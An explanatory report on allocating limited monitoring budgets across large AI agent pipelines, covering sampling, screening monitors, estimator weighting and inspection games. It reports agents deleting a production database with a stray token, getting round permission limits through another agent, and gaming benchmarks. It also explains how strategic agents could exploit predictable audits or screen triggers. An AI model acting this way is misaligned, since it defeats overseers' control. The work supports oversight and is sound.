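# Which agents to watch when overseeing large automated pipelines with a limited budget

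## The decision: which agents to watch when not all can be watched

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that acts with some independence to complete a task. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. This loop distinguishes an agent from a program that answers a question once and stops. An agent can edit files, run commands, query a database or write to a customer, and when one attempt fails it can try another.

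A pipeline is a set of agents that pass work to one another to produce a finished result. At an insurer, one agent might read incoming claims, another compare them with the policy and a third prepare the payment. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, ran a much larger pipeline, with hundreds of agents working at the same time on a single project. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that they produced over a million lines of code and trillions of tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. The agents had fixed roles, and Fortune (2026) compared them to a software team of planners, workers and judges.

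Each agent in a pipeline can leave a transcript, a record of what it saw, reasoned and did during one task. A monitor checks an agent's work for failures. It may be a person, another model or a simple program that looks for forbidden commands. Few organisations with large pipelines can afford to have a monitor read every transcript closely, so they have to choose which agents to watch.

### Why nobody reads everything

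The volume of agent work has grown much faster than the number of people who can read it. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, reported merging about 2,500 code changes a day into its codebase in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day in September. Those figures probably overstate the growth, because they seem to compare an average with a peak. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) describes a chart showing about 17,000 changes a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on 9 September. Even 17,000 is several times the May figure, and few companies could multiply their reviewing staff like that over one summer. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that once most developers had several agents running, the team could work only as fast as people could review code.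 Anthropic now reserves human review for regulated or critical code.

Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, thinks that people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents. That is an opinion with no measurement behind it, but even a hundred times as many would be well short of the roughly 10,000 agents that, as Davenport mentions, OpenAI set to work on one problem. Reviews also get worse as the load grows. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, describe approval fatigue, in which reviewers who must approve every action start approving without looking. They add that five agents in a row can turn one operation into five requests. A generative model produced the first version of their catalogue of threats and an expert then checked it, so it is better as a warning than as evidence of how often this happens.

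Budget doesn't constrain everyone who oversees agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) examined how 17 developers supervised their coding agents and found that monetary and computing costs mattered little in their decisions. Most worked at well-resourced technology firms, 12 of them at the same one, and they gave their agents fairly small tasks that were easy to review afterwards. The budget becomes a constraint when tasks get longer and there are more agents to watch.

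### Recording, screening and careful review

"Watching" an agent can mean recording, automated screening or careful review, which require very different amounts of resources. Recording means saving the transcript, which takes storage and some engineering but no reading. In automated screening, a program or a model gives each transcript a score or a flag. Careful review takes the most resources, because a person, or a strong model with time and tools, must reconstruct what the agent did, work out the consequences and reach a judgement. For a long task, this can take a person hours.

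An organisation's monitoring budget is the amount of checking it can do, whether measured in transcripts, tokens, money or reviewer hours. Screening uses this budget in proportion to the amount of work screened. Clinton points out that most scanning tools charge by consumption, so the bill rises with the amount of code. *AgentSoV* (2026), a paper on where to place monitors among agents, makes the same point about checks at every step, which become expensive when a language model has to judge each one. One response is to use less demanding checks to choose where to run the more demanding ones. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists a series of checks of this sort, starting with probes on a model's internal activity, followed by a reviewing model, automated investigation and finally human review.

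Three measures describe how well such an arrangement works. Coverage is the share of agent activity that at least one monitor examines. Recall is the share of real failures that a monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless transcripts that it flags. A screen that examines every transcript has full coverage but can still have poor recall. False alarms matter because each one that reaches a careful reviewer takes time that could have gone to a real failure.

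Until models get better at careful review, an organisation that can afford to scan everything will still have to ration it. Clinton expects the price of a scan to keep falling and advises security teams to ask what they would run if scanning were nearly free. On that view the shortage is temporary, but a scan and a careful review differ in quality as well as price. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tested how well models find the consequential decisions in an agent's work and tie them to evidence. Even with well-organised context, the models had considerable room for improvement, and better retrieval of the evidence sometimes came with a weaker grasp of the decision itself. The test used models such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi K3, and newer ones may well do better.

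### Four ways to spend the budget

One strategy is to watch *chokepoint agents*, which all or most work must pass through before it has an effect. An earlier Cursor swarm had one, an integrator that resolved conflicts between the workers' changes. A monitor there can see what the pipeline is about to deliver without following every worker. But chokepoints also slow the pipeline, because work queues at them. According to The Decoder, Cursor's integrator created more bottlenecks than it removed.

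An organisation can also rely on *random audits*, which check work chosen by chance with known probabilities. A manager who opens whichever transcripts are on top of the pile is not running a random audit, because nobody knows what chance the others had of being there. A targeted audit picks work because some signal, such as an automated flag or a change to the code that handles payments, suggests higher risk. Many schemes combine the two by drawing at random but giving riskier work a higher chance of selection.

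In *peer monitoring*, the agents in the pipeline check and report on one another. This appeals to organisations short of reviewers because they can add checking capacity as easily as they add workers. It works only if the agents notice failures and report them.

*Full logging* means keeping every transcript, whether or not anyone reads it. Logging alone doesn't detect problems, but it lets investigators search past transcripts, sometimes months of them, once they know what to look for.

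Organisations combine these. Clinton's account of Anthropic describes all four: people must approve changes to the most sensitive codebases, human reviewers see a risk-weighted sample of the automated approvals, several narrowly specialised agents examine each proposed change, and every approval, tool call and message between agents goes into a central security log. Organisations must therefore decide how much of the budget to put where. *AgentSoV* found no dedicated benchmark for placing monitors on a budget. Anyone deciding this must draw on mathematical theory, experiments with teams of agents, trials of audits among people, and the records of companies that already do this.

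### What a check is for

The most familiar aim is to stop harm. For that, the check has to finish before the action takes effect, so all the work subject to it has to wait. Many firms already let some changes go live without waiting for human review, or plan to. In a VentureBeat survey from August 2026, 56% of respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents said they already let certain changes go live on automated evaluation alone, or were preparing to within a year. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) compares this with 75% in July. Such a steep fall in one month may be partly due to who answered, but both figures are above half.

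Checks can also deter misconduct. Timing matters less for this purpose, because an audit next week can still discourage misconduct today if those being audited expect it and change their behavior in response. Software agents may not meet that condition. For example, the threat of an audit won't deter an agent that has misread its instructions.

A third purpose is to estimate how common a failure is. This requires a sample with known odds of selection, which can give a good estimate even if it misses nearly every individual failure. A targeted audit may catch far more failures but give a poor estimate of the overall rate, because the reviewers looked where they expected trouble.

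Overseers may also need to find out which agent introduced a fault discovered in the finished product, and what information that agent was using. This requires records from every agent that handled the work, including the many that nobody had reason to suspect at the time.

### Five kinds of failure

How well a strategy works depends on what goes wrong. The simplest case is *a single rare serious act*. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a platform for car rental firms, along with its backups. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, recounts that the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, where changes are tested, when it hit a credential mismatch. It chose to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Thirty hours later, the founder was still working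 to restore service. One agent did all the damage during one task, and a reviewer who read the transcript the next morning could have explained the loss but would have been too late to prevent it.

A fault that spreads downstream may look trivial where it starts. Nguyen and colleagues describe an agent that extracts the wrong user number from a conversation. The next agent accepts the number as valid and looks up somebody else's account. Every later agent may do its job correctly on the input it received, so a reviewer who reads only the later transcripts may find nothing wrong.

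Some failures consist of *many small harms visible only in aggregate*. Suppose the insurer's pipeline underpays each claim by a few dollars. A careful reader of any single transcript would put the difference down to rounding or a judgement call. They would have to compare thousands of claims to see that the errors all run in the insurer's favour.

*Collusion or shared blind spots* defeat checks by one agent on another. Agents collude when they act together to get round a control. Clinton reports something similar but milder at Anthropic, where an agent that investigates incidents had no permission to deploy fixes. After a model upgrade, it asked a second agent that could write code to push the fix. Neither agent seems to have meant any harm, and a human review gate caught the attempt, but the limits on the first agent had not taken into account its access to the second.

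Agents can share blind spots without any contact with each other. Shared blind spots produce correlated errors, which are mistakes that several agents or monitors tend to make on the same cases. Reviewing agents that run on the same model probably share biases and blind spots even if each has a narrow task, though Clinton argues that separate agents with narrow tasks do not. Separate instructions direct their attention to different things, but all of them have the same gaps in knowledge.

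The last is *activity outside the monitored system*, such as when an employee runs an unapproved agent on a laptop, or an agent starts a process on a server that sends nothing to the log. Reid and colleagues distinguish deployments where one organisation governs every agent, deployments where several organisations share a set of rules, and the open internet, which has no central authority. The organisation's reach shrinks at each step. If a company's pipeline hands part of a job to a supplier's agent, the company may see only what that agent returns.

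### A running example

A hypothetical software company controls every agent in its pipeline, which has one planner, 40 coding agents, four reviewing agents and one merging agent. The planner divides the day's requests into tasks and assigns them. A coding agent writes and tests the code for its task, then passes the change to a reviewing agent, which approves it or sends it back. The merging agent combines the approved changes, resolves conflicts between them and puts the result into the product that customers use. The numbers are invented, but the structure is similar to that of Cursor's earlier swarm, which had workers, a judge and an integrator.

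The coding agents produce 10,000 transcripts a day. Twenty of these contain a serious failure, such as deleting customer data, disabling a test so that a faulty change gets through, or leaving a security hole. The company can carefully review 300 transcripts a day, but it doesn't know beforehand which 20 are the bad ones, or whether they come from many coding agents or from one. It can use its reviews to check work that is about to pass through the merging agent, sample transcripts at random, examine cases that the reviewing agents report, or search the log after something has broken.

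## What random and targeted sampling can find

If the software company draws its 300 daily reviews purely at random, on most days it will find none of the 20 failures among its 10,000 transcripts. Each failure has a 3% chance (300 in 10,000) of being sampled, so the reviewers can expect to find 20 × 0.03 = 0.6 failures a day on average.

The chance of finding at least one failure is easiest to get from the chance of missing them all. Each bad transcript stays out of the sample with probability 0.97, and all 20 stay out with probability of about 0.97²⁰, or 54%. That leaves a 46% chance of at least one find. For n reviews of N transcripts, of which D are bad:

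chance of at least one find ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^D

The formula is approximate because reviewers never draw the same transcript twice, but here the error is well under a tenth of a percentage point. The formula also gives the number of reviews needed for any target chance of a find. For a 95% chance, the company would need about 1,390 reviews a day, more than four times its budget.

The chance of finding a failure depends as much on the number of failures as on the budget. With 200 failures a day, 300 random reviews would almost certainly find at least one. With a single failure, the chance drops to 3%, and raising it to 95% would take 9,500 reviews. Random audits are therefore a poor defence against one rare serious act, such as the deletion of PocketOS's database. They work better against recurring faults. If the same cause produces 20 failures every day, 300 reviews a day have about a 5% chance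 of missing all of them over five days.

These figures hold only if reviewers recognise every failure they read and the agents behave the same way however likely they are to be checked. If reviewers recognise only 80% of the failures they read, the daily chance of finding one falls from 46% to 38%.

### When one agent produces all the failures

Suppose each of the 40 coding agents produces 250 transcripts a day, and one agent with a misconfigured tool produces all 20 failures. The chance of finding a failure is still 46%, because the formula depends only on how many transcripts are bad. But finding one now makes it much easier to find others. Failures make up 8% of that agent's transcripts, compared with 0.2% of all transcripts, so reading another 30 from that agent would have a better than 90% chance of turning up a second failure. If the 20 failures were spread evenly over the agents, reading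 another 30 transcripts from the agent with the first failure would probably turn up no others.

Reading one agent's whole day of work means reviewers learn the context only once, but it takes 250 of the 300 reviews and has a 1 in 40 chance of picking the faulty agent. The average number of finds per review is the same as with random sampling, but reviewers usually find nothing and occasionally get all the finds at once.

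Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the work into groups, called strata, and drawing a set number from each. With one stratum per agent, the company would read seven or eight transcripts from each agent every day. This hardly helps when the faulty agent has an ordinary workload, since the chance of finding a failure rises only from 46% to 47%. It helps much more when the faulty agent does little work. If that agent handles only 25 tasks and gets 20 of them wrong, a simple random sample still has a 46% chance of finding a failure, but seven reviews of the agent's work must include at least two failures, because only five of its transcripts are sound. Stratifying also builds up a record on every agent. After 20 working days, the reviewers will have read about 150 transcripts from each, including about 12 failures from an agent that fails 8% of the time.

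### Base rates and the screening monitor

A screening monitor that scans all 10,000 transcripts with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate would flag 18 of the 20 failures and 499 of the 9,980 harmless transcripts, 517 in all. Reviewers who read 300 of these, chosen at random, would find about 10 failures a day (300 × 18/517), 17 times as many as they would find without the screen.

Even so, only 3.5% of the flags are real because of the base-rate effect. Harmless transcripts outnumber failures by 499 to 1, so wrongly flagging a small share of them produces far more flags than catching most of the failures. Recall of 90% means that the screen flags 90% of failures. The share of flags that are real also depends on how common failures are. If 2,000 of the 10,000 transcripts were failures, 82% of the same screen's flags would be real.

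When failures are rare, reducing false alarms usually helps more than raising recall. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the company would have about 118 flags, so it could read them all and find the 18 failures among them. With perfect recall but the old false-alarm rate, it would find fewer than 12. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, reached the same conclusion at Pinterest, where they estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks the rules. If that share is 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. They therefore tune their labelling model mainly to avoid false alarms, subject to a minimum recall.

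A screen's performance can also vary widely with the kind of failure. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, built scanners that read transcripts of agents taking standard tests and look for flaws in the tests. GPT-5.4 had a recall of 93% on tasks that an agent could pass by guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a recall of 17% on broken tools, and only 12% of the flaws it flagged were real. Newer models would probably do better, and the researchers didn't try to get the best possible performance from these. But a company that measures its screen's recall on one kind of failure shouldn't assume the same figure for another.

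Targeted sampling doesn't always require a model. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests picking transcripts where the agent ran into tool errors, hit a token limit, or succeeded in so few steps that it may have found an unintended shortcut.

### What the screen misses

If all 300 reviews go to flagged transcripts, the company can't tell what share of failures its screen catches. Finding ten failures a day would be almost equally likely if the pipeline had 20 failures and the screen caught 90% of them, or if it had 200 and the screen caught 9%.

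A screen may miss a whole category of failure. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes agents that were supposed to fix a software bug but looked up the official fix in the project's history. When the researchers showed one such action to Claude Opus 4.6, the model rated it as a routine step. It recognised the problem only after they gave it a report describing the exploit.

Hodoscope is a tool that chooses which actions to review without needing a list of known failures. It compares the actions of one group of agents with those of other groups, such as different models on the same test, and directs reviewers first to actions that are unusually common in one group. In three trials, reviewers following its order would have reached the first confirmed misbehaviour after 1 to 4 actions on average, compared with 6 to 91 under uniform random sampling. A failure common to every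 group won't stand out, which is a concern when all the agents run on the same model. This kind of search also doesn't show how common a failure is.

The company therefore also needs to review a random sample of unflagged work, as OpenAI does when monitoring its own agents. Moving 50 of the 300 daily reviews to the 9,483 unflagged transcripts would reduce the number of failures it finds by less than two a day. If the screen were missing 182 of 200 failures, those 50 reviews would have a 62% chance of finding at least one on the first day, and about a 95% chance within three days.

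If the screen is as good as the company hopes, though, the reviewers may read unflagged work for months and find nothing. After 60 days they will have made 3,000 such checks. If they have found no failures, the *rule of three* gives an upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean checks in a row is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after 3,000 clean checks, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%.

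Medical researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that they must also consider how thoroughly investigators looked for it. According to Mohl and colleagues, a reviewer who catches every flaw would need about 60 clean transcripts to rule out a 5% flaw rate. Human graders, whom they assume to catch 80% of flaws, would need about 75, and scanners that catch half would need about 120.

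Even a bound of 0.1% allows nine or ten missed failures a day across 9,483 unflagged transcripts. If the screen catches 18 a day, the company can say only that the screen's recall is at least about 65%, even after two months without finding a miss. Mohl and colleagues suggest using about 100 confirmed failures to measure recall precisely. At one failure in 500 transcripts, the company would have to review about 50,000 random transcripts to find that many, which would take its whole budget for more than five months.

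### Correcting for unequal odds

A sample that favours suspicious work can still give a fair estimate of the overall failure rate, provided the company knows each transcript's odds of selection. The standard method is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952. It counts each failure found as 1/p failures, where p is the probability that the transcript would enter the sample:

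estimated total = sum of 1/p over the failures found

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many samples. A failure that has probability p of being selected adds 1/p to the total if it is selected and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds exactly one. This requires every transcript to have some chance of selection, because weighting cannot account for failures that reviewers could never have found.

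In the example, a flagged transcript has a 250 in 517 chance of review, so each failure found there counts as about two. An unflagged transcript has a 50 in 9,483 chance, so each failure found there counts as about 190. On a typical day the reviewers find nine flagged failures and no unflagged ones, which gives an estimate of 19 failures. About one day in 95 they find an unflagged failure, and the estimate jumps above 200. The estimates average out to the correct 20 in the long run, but a single day's estimate isn't very useful, so the company would have to pool several months of results.

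Leaving the weights out can make a screen look much better than it is. Mohl and colleagues reviewed a larger share of flagged transcripts than of unflagged ones. In the reviewed sample, GPT-5.4 had caught 14 of the 20 cases where a test didn't make clear what form the answer should take, a raw recall of 70%. Weighting lowered the estimate to 25%, because each miss in the sample represented many more among the unflagged transcripts that nobody had read. With so few cases, the estimate is uncertain, with a range of 13% to 51%. The graders could also see the scanners' output, which may have biased their judgements towards it.

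An organisation can let the chance of review rise smoothly with risk instead of dividing work into flagged and unflagged. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues give each item a chance proportional to its number of views multiplied by a risk score, plus a small minimum so that every item can be selected. Over a year of daily use, this put 6 to 11 times as many violations into the sample as sampling by views alone. When they made the risk score less accurate in a simulation, the estimates stayed correct on average but their margins of error grew by up to 63%.

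Too much targeting makes the estimate worse. In the same simulation, weighting by the risk score narrowed the margin of error by about 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power, which concentrates the sample on the riskiest items, made the margin nearly three times as wide as weighting by the score itself did. The few violations with low scores rarely entered the sample, and any that did had a very large weight in the estimate. Dobi and colleagues recommend the mildest targeting that finds enough violations.

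### Sampling in proportion to value

Financial auditors have long faced a similar problem, because a company's accounts contain a few very large entries and many small ones. In *monetary-unit sampling*, they pick individual dollars at random and check the whole entry each dollar belongs to, so each draw is 100 times as likely to select a $100,000 entry as a $1,000 one. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009), which applies the same idea to batches of ballots, explains that auditors sample in proportion to the largest error an item could contain, which for an account they take to be its reported value.

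For each dollar drawn, the auditor records the fraction by which its entry is overstated, which is 10% for an entry of $10,000 that should be $9,000. The average of these fractions estimates the misstated share of all the money. It needs no further weighting, because larger entries were already more likely to be selected.

A software company could sample by possible damage instead of dollars. Suppose 100 of the day's transcripts involve payments or customer data and the company values them at 50 units each, with the other 9,900 at one unit each, for a total of 14,900 units. If it starts at a random point and reviews the transcript containing roughly every fiftieth unit, its 300 reviews will cover all 100 sensitive transcripts and about 200 of the others. Each of the 9,900 has about a 2% chance of being reviewed.

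Monetary-unit sampling selects accounts in proportion to their recorded values, so it is unlikely to select an account that shows $1,000 but should show $1 million. This makes it much better at finding overstatements than understatements. Overseers of a pipeline face the same problem if they value work by the task an agent received. An agent deleted PocketOS's database during a routine task, which would have had a low value.

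Auditors can also save effort by stopping early. In *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023) developed error margins that remain valid after every check, so an auditor can stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough. Their method also uses predictions of which entries are wrong to guide the sampling. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combined labels from three inexpensive models with human checks to estimate how many news headlines contained misinformation. Its method needed 616 human labels to reach an interval ten percentage points wide, compared with 742 for the best rival method. But 55% of those headlines were misinformation, and an interval that wide would be almost useless for estimating a failure rate of 0.2%.

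### Finding errors and measuring them with the same audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) wants to audit the people who owe the most unpaid tax, and it must also estimate how much tax goes unpaid overall. It has traditionally run two separate programmes, one of targeted audits and one of about 15,000 random audits a year. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) worked with the agency to test whether a single set of audits could serve both purposes.

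One study used the results of the IRS's random audits from 2006 to 2014, with 500 pieces of information about each tax return. Because auditors had already examined all these returns, the researchers could see what different selection rules would have found. Each year, a rule could choose 600 returns from a pool of more than 10,000. The results became available a year late, as they often do at the IRS, so the first two years' choices were random.

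*Adaptive Bin Sampling* starts with a model that predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would yield. In the paper's two highlighted versions, it spends 80% of the budget on the returns with the highest predictions. It then sorts the returns into bins of similar predicted yield. For each remaining audit, it picks a bin at random, favoring those with higher predicted yields, and then picks a return uniformly at random from that bin. Every return has a known chance of selection, so the Horvitz-Thompson estimator applies. A minimum chance for each bin keeps the estimator's weights from becoming too extreme.

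The table compares two versions of this method with three simpler rules. Bias is the average error of the estimate of unpaid tax, and typical error also includes how much the estimate varies from one sample to another.

| Rule for choosing 600 audits a year | Extra tax found | Bias | Typical error | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6M | 16.4% | 21.5% | 36.5% |
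| 90% highest predictions, 10% random | $41.3M | 6.1% | 10.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, more targeted | $41.5M | 0.4% | 34.2% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, less targeted | $40.5M | 0.6% | 26.8% | 38.3% |
| All random | $12.7M | 1.5% | 13.1% | 53.1% |

Adaptive Bin Sampling found more than three times as much tax as random audits and nearly as much as pure targeting, with almost no bias. Agencies can therefore have unbiased estimates at little cost in revenue, as Henderson and colleagues conclude, but in any one year those estimates were less accurate than the biased ones from the rule that made 10% of its choices at random. With 480 of the 600 audits going to the top predictions, only 120 were left to represent all the other returns. The simpler rule avoided this problem by using its model, which was also trained on earlier years, to predict the yield of every unaudited return.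 However, nothing guarantees that its bias will stay small, and outside an experiment nobody knows how large it is. Many US agencies can't easily accept that because they must produce statistically valid estimates, but a software company that wants a reasonable figure for this month might.

The results may not carry over fully to agent transcripts. Nearly half of the random audits led to a correction of at least $200, but only one in 500 of the company's transcripts contains a failure. The unbiased estimates would vary far more with failures that rare. The researchers also assumed that every audit costs the same, and they left out any effect of audits on how honestly people file.

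Their test also treats each audit result as correct, but real auditors miss things. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reports that the IRS adjusts its estimate of underreported individual tax for what examiners failed to detect, which raises the figure for 2014 to 2016 from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. The agency had not investigated why its examiners miss so much, and it would not have learned the reason from a larger or better-weighted sample.

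## Audit games: when those watched respond to the odds of being checked

The sampling calculations above assume that the software company's pipeline produces 20 failures a day whether reviewers read 3% of the transcripts or 30%. But people who stand to gain from breaking a rule often consider their chances of getting caught, and an agent pursuing its own goal might do the same. Game theorists, who use mathematics to study decisions that depend on what others decide, call these situations inspection games. Dresher (1962) analysed an early one for the RAND Corporation in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*. An inspector with a limited number of inspections has to choose which events in a series to investigate, such as seismic events under a nuclear test ban. Researchers have since applied the idea to tax audits, fare evasion and pollution.

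### When a violation stops paying

In the simplest version, an inspector either checks or doesn't, and an inspectee either complies or violates. Complying is worth nothing. A violation brings a gain g if the inspector misses it and a loss L if the inspector catches it. If p is the chance of detection, a violation is worth on average:

(1 − p)g − pL

The inspectee does better by complying when this is negative. Setting it to zero gives the lowest detection probability that removes the temptation:

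p = g/(g + L)

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition for states that have signed an arms control treaty. If an undetected violation is worth 1 to a state and a detected one carries a penalty of 9, the inspector must catch at least 10% of violations.

The 10% threshold applies to the chance of detection, which is lower than the chance of an audit if reviewers miss things. If a reviewer notices only half of the violations they read, the audit rate has to be 20%. If the loss from being caught were only as large as the gain from an undetected violation, the threshold would be 50%, and this reviewer would have to read everything. If the loss were any smaller, even reading everything would not be enough.

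False alarms raise the required audit rate further, because they penalise inspectees who comply. Avenhaus includes this penalty in the payoff for complying. If the same reviewer wrongly accuses 5% of the compliant work they read, and every accusation carries a penalty of 9 whether or not it is right, the required rate rises from 20% to about 22%.

The software company reviews 3% of its transcripts. If its reviewers notice half of the violations they read, the detection probability is 1.5%, and the loss would have to be about 66 times the gain to deter a violation. Now suppose the reviewers notice every violation they read, but review is targeted using the earlier split between flagged and unflagged work. A flagged transcript has a 48% chance of review, so a loss slightly larger than the gain would be enough. An unflagged transcript has a 50 in 9,483 chance, so the loss would have to be about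 189 times the gain. An agent that can tell what triggers the screen can avoid being flagged, so the screen does little to deter it.

Violators can also exploit differences in what reviewers notice. A reviewer who notices only 17% of one kind of violation, as one of Mohl and colleagues' scanners did with broken tools, would have to audit 59% of the work to reach the 10% threshold for that kind. If violators can choose the kind that reviewers usually miss, the company can learn little about deterrence from an average recall of 50%.

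### Announcing the rate and keeping to it

In July 1997, a Munich newspaper reported the city treasurer's complaint that the transport network's ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus uses the case to show what happens when neither side commits to a strategy. Inspections would be a waste of money if every passenger paid, but without them, passengers who thought only of the cost would stop paying. In the game's equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, both therefore act at random.

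In an invented example, a ticket costs €3, the fine for fare dodging is €60 and each check costs €1.50. Inspectors check 5% of passengers, because at that rate the average fine a fare dodger pays per trip equals the ticket price. Passengers dodge the fare 2.5% of the time, because at that rate the average fine collected per check equals the cost of the check. The amount of cheating depends on the cost of checking and the size of the fine, so a higher fare would lead to more checks but no more cheating.

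Fines in Munich should therefore have covered the cost of the inspectors, but they did not. Avenhaus says that the rate of checks was close to the model's recommended rate, and suggests that fines fell short partly because regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone. If so, the dodgers were less likely to pay a fine than the overall rate of checks implied.

An inspector can do better by announcing a checking rate and committing to it. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) calls this inspector leadership. If the announced rate is slightly above the threshold, the inspectee's best choice is always to comply. The inspector checks about as often as in the equilibrium without commitment, but violations stop. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) compares this with cryptography, where a good method stays secure even when everyone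 knows how it works. The company can publish the odds as long as nobody can predict which transcripts it will check.

Keeping to the announced rate is hard. Once everyone complies, every audit looks like a waste, and a manager who sees months of clean results will be tempted to cut the budget. If the cut takes the detection rate below the threshold, violations become worthwhile again. Clean results may also mean that reviewers are missing violations. Pollrich (2017) also points out in *Mediated audits* that others can hardly tell whether an auditor is following a random policy. A company could address this by recording how it made each draw and letting an outsider check the records.

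### Why predictable audits fail

An audit schedule can fail even when it has enough audits. In Dresher's game, the inspectee can count the inspector's visits and knows when none are left. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves a more general version, in which the inspectee may violate more than once and each violation can bring a different reward. The inspector catches a violation only by inspecting when it happens. Suppose there is one inspection in a five-day week and the inspectee plans a single violation, gaining 1 if it goes undetected and losing 9 if it is detected.

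If the inspector always comes on Friday, the inspectee can safely break the rules on Monday. Choosing the day at random, with a 20% chance for each weekday, isn't much better, because the inspectee can wait for the visit and break the rules the next day. This works in four weeks out of five.

The best schedule in von Stengel's solution gives each day from Monday to Thursday a 1 in 14 chance of inspection and Friday a 10 in 14 chance. The inspector usually waits until Friday because the inspectee can violate without being caught once the visit is over. Waiting for the visit before violating therefore works in only 4 weeks out of 14. Violating on Monday without waiting is worth the same on average, since the 1 in 14 chance of losing 9 offsets most of the gain. The inspectee can expect at most 0.29 a week, compared with 0.8 when inspection is equally likely every day.

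A company that reviews work as it arrives and stops after 300 transcripts has the same weakness, because nothing after the 300th gets checked. If it keeps complete logs, it can wait until the day is over and draw its sample from all 10,000 transcripts. For checks that must happen before an action takes effect, it can instead give each piece of work an independent 3% chance of review, so that earlier draws can't be used to predict later ones. It would then need 300 reviews on an average day, but more than about 328 on one day in 20. In *Efficient Committed Budget for Implementing Target Audit Probability for Many Inspectees*, Yim studies the smallest budget that can deliver a promised audit probability, since any capacity reserved beyond that could do more good elsewhere.

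### Random audits against fixed rules

Economists reached a similar conclusion about randomness while studying a different problem. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considered an investor and a firm whose income is hidden from the investor unless someone pays for an audit. Townsend began with fixed rules, under which a given report either always leads to an audit or never does. The best fixed rule resembles ordinary debt. The firm pays a set amount and is audited only if it reports too little income to pay it. Insurance with a deductible works similarly, since the insurer investigates only losses large enough for a claim.

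Townsend then showed by example that random audits can do better. Suppose a firm earns either 100 or 40, and has to pay the investor 60 after a good year and 20 after a bad one. After a good year, the firm keeps 40 if it reports honestly. If it reports a bad year, it keeps 80 if there is no audit and nothing if there is one. Under the fixed rule, the investor audits every report of a bad year. But auditing half of them at random would leave a lying firm with 40 on average, the same as an honest one. The investor can therefore halve the cost of auditing without making lying worthwhile. If the firm dislikes risk, even fewer audits will do.

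Mookherjee and Png found in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* that when a government audits taxpayers or an insurer audits claims, some random auditing is optimal in very general circumstances. They also found that the auditor should reward people whose reports an audit confirms. The reward deters lying in the same way as a larger penalty, because anyone who lies and is audited misses out on it.

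The result depends on assumptions about the auditor. According to *Disputes, Debt and Equity* (Duncan and Nolan, 2017), this line of work assumes that audits are accurate and that the auditor can commit to carrying them out. Their model drops the first assumption. If an audit can wrongly contradict an honest report, a cautious borrower will want smaller penalties. Smaller penalties deter less, so the lender has to audit more often, and the best contract often goes back to auditing every report below a certain level. They add that such fixed rules could also return in earlier work by Krasa and Villamil, when the lender couldn't commit. In that case the lender audits only if it expects to recover more than the audit costs.

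Both results use payments between the two sides. A company can't fine its software agents, so a model without payments may be closer to its situation. In *Costly state verification with Limited Commitment*, Ahmadzadeh (2024) finds that without payments, a fixed policy is optimal if the auditor can make certain commitments and has a greater "fear of ruin" than the party being audited. Random audits are therefore not always better than fixed rules, even when the audited party is strategic. The case for random audits is strongest when audits are accurate, penalties are large and the auditor keeps its promises.

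### Several targets and one review

An auditor with several things to protect must also decide how to divide the checks among them. In a *security game*, a defender with too few guards chooses the odds of protecting each target, and an attacker who knows those odds picks the best target to attack. Blocki and colleagues turned this into an audit game by letting the defender also choose how severely to punish a violator. Their main example is a hospital trying to stop employees from looking at patients' records without good reason. Harsher punishment deters more but also does harm, for example by creating a fearful workplace.

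Suppose the software company can review one of three areas of code each day. A successful violation is worth 10 in the payment code, 6 in the customer database and 2 in the internal tools. A review always catches a violation and prevents any gain, but the violator faces no further penalty. If the company reviews an area with probability p, a violation there is worth (1 − p) times its full value on average.

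The company wants to make the violator's best option as poor as possible. If one area is more attractive than the others, moving some of the reviewing to it will help, so the best mix makes the areas that receive reviews equally attractive. Calling that common value c, and ignoring the internal tools for now:

(1 − c/10) + (1 − c/6) = 1

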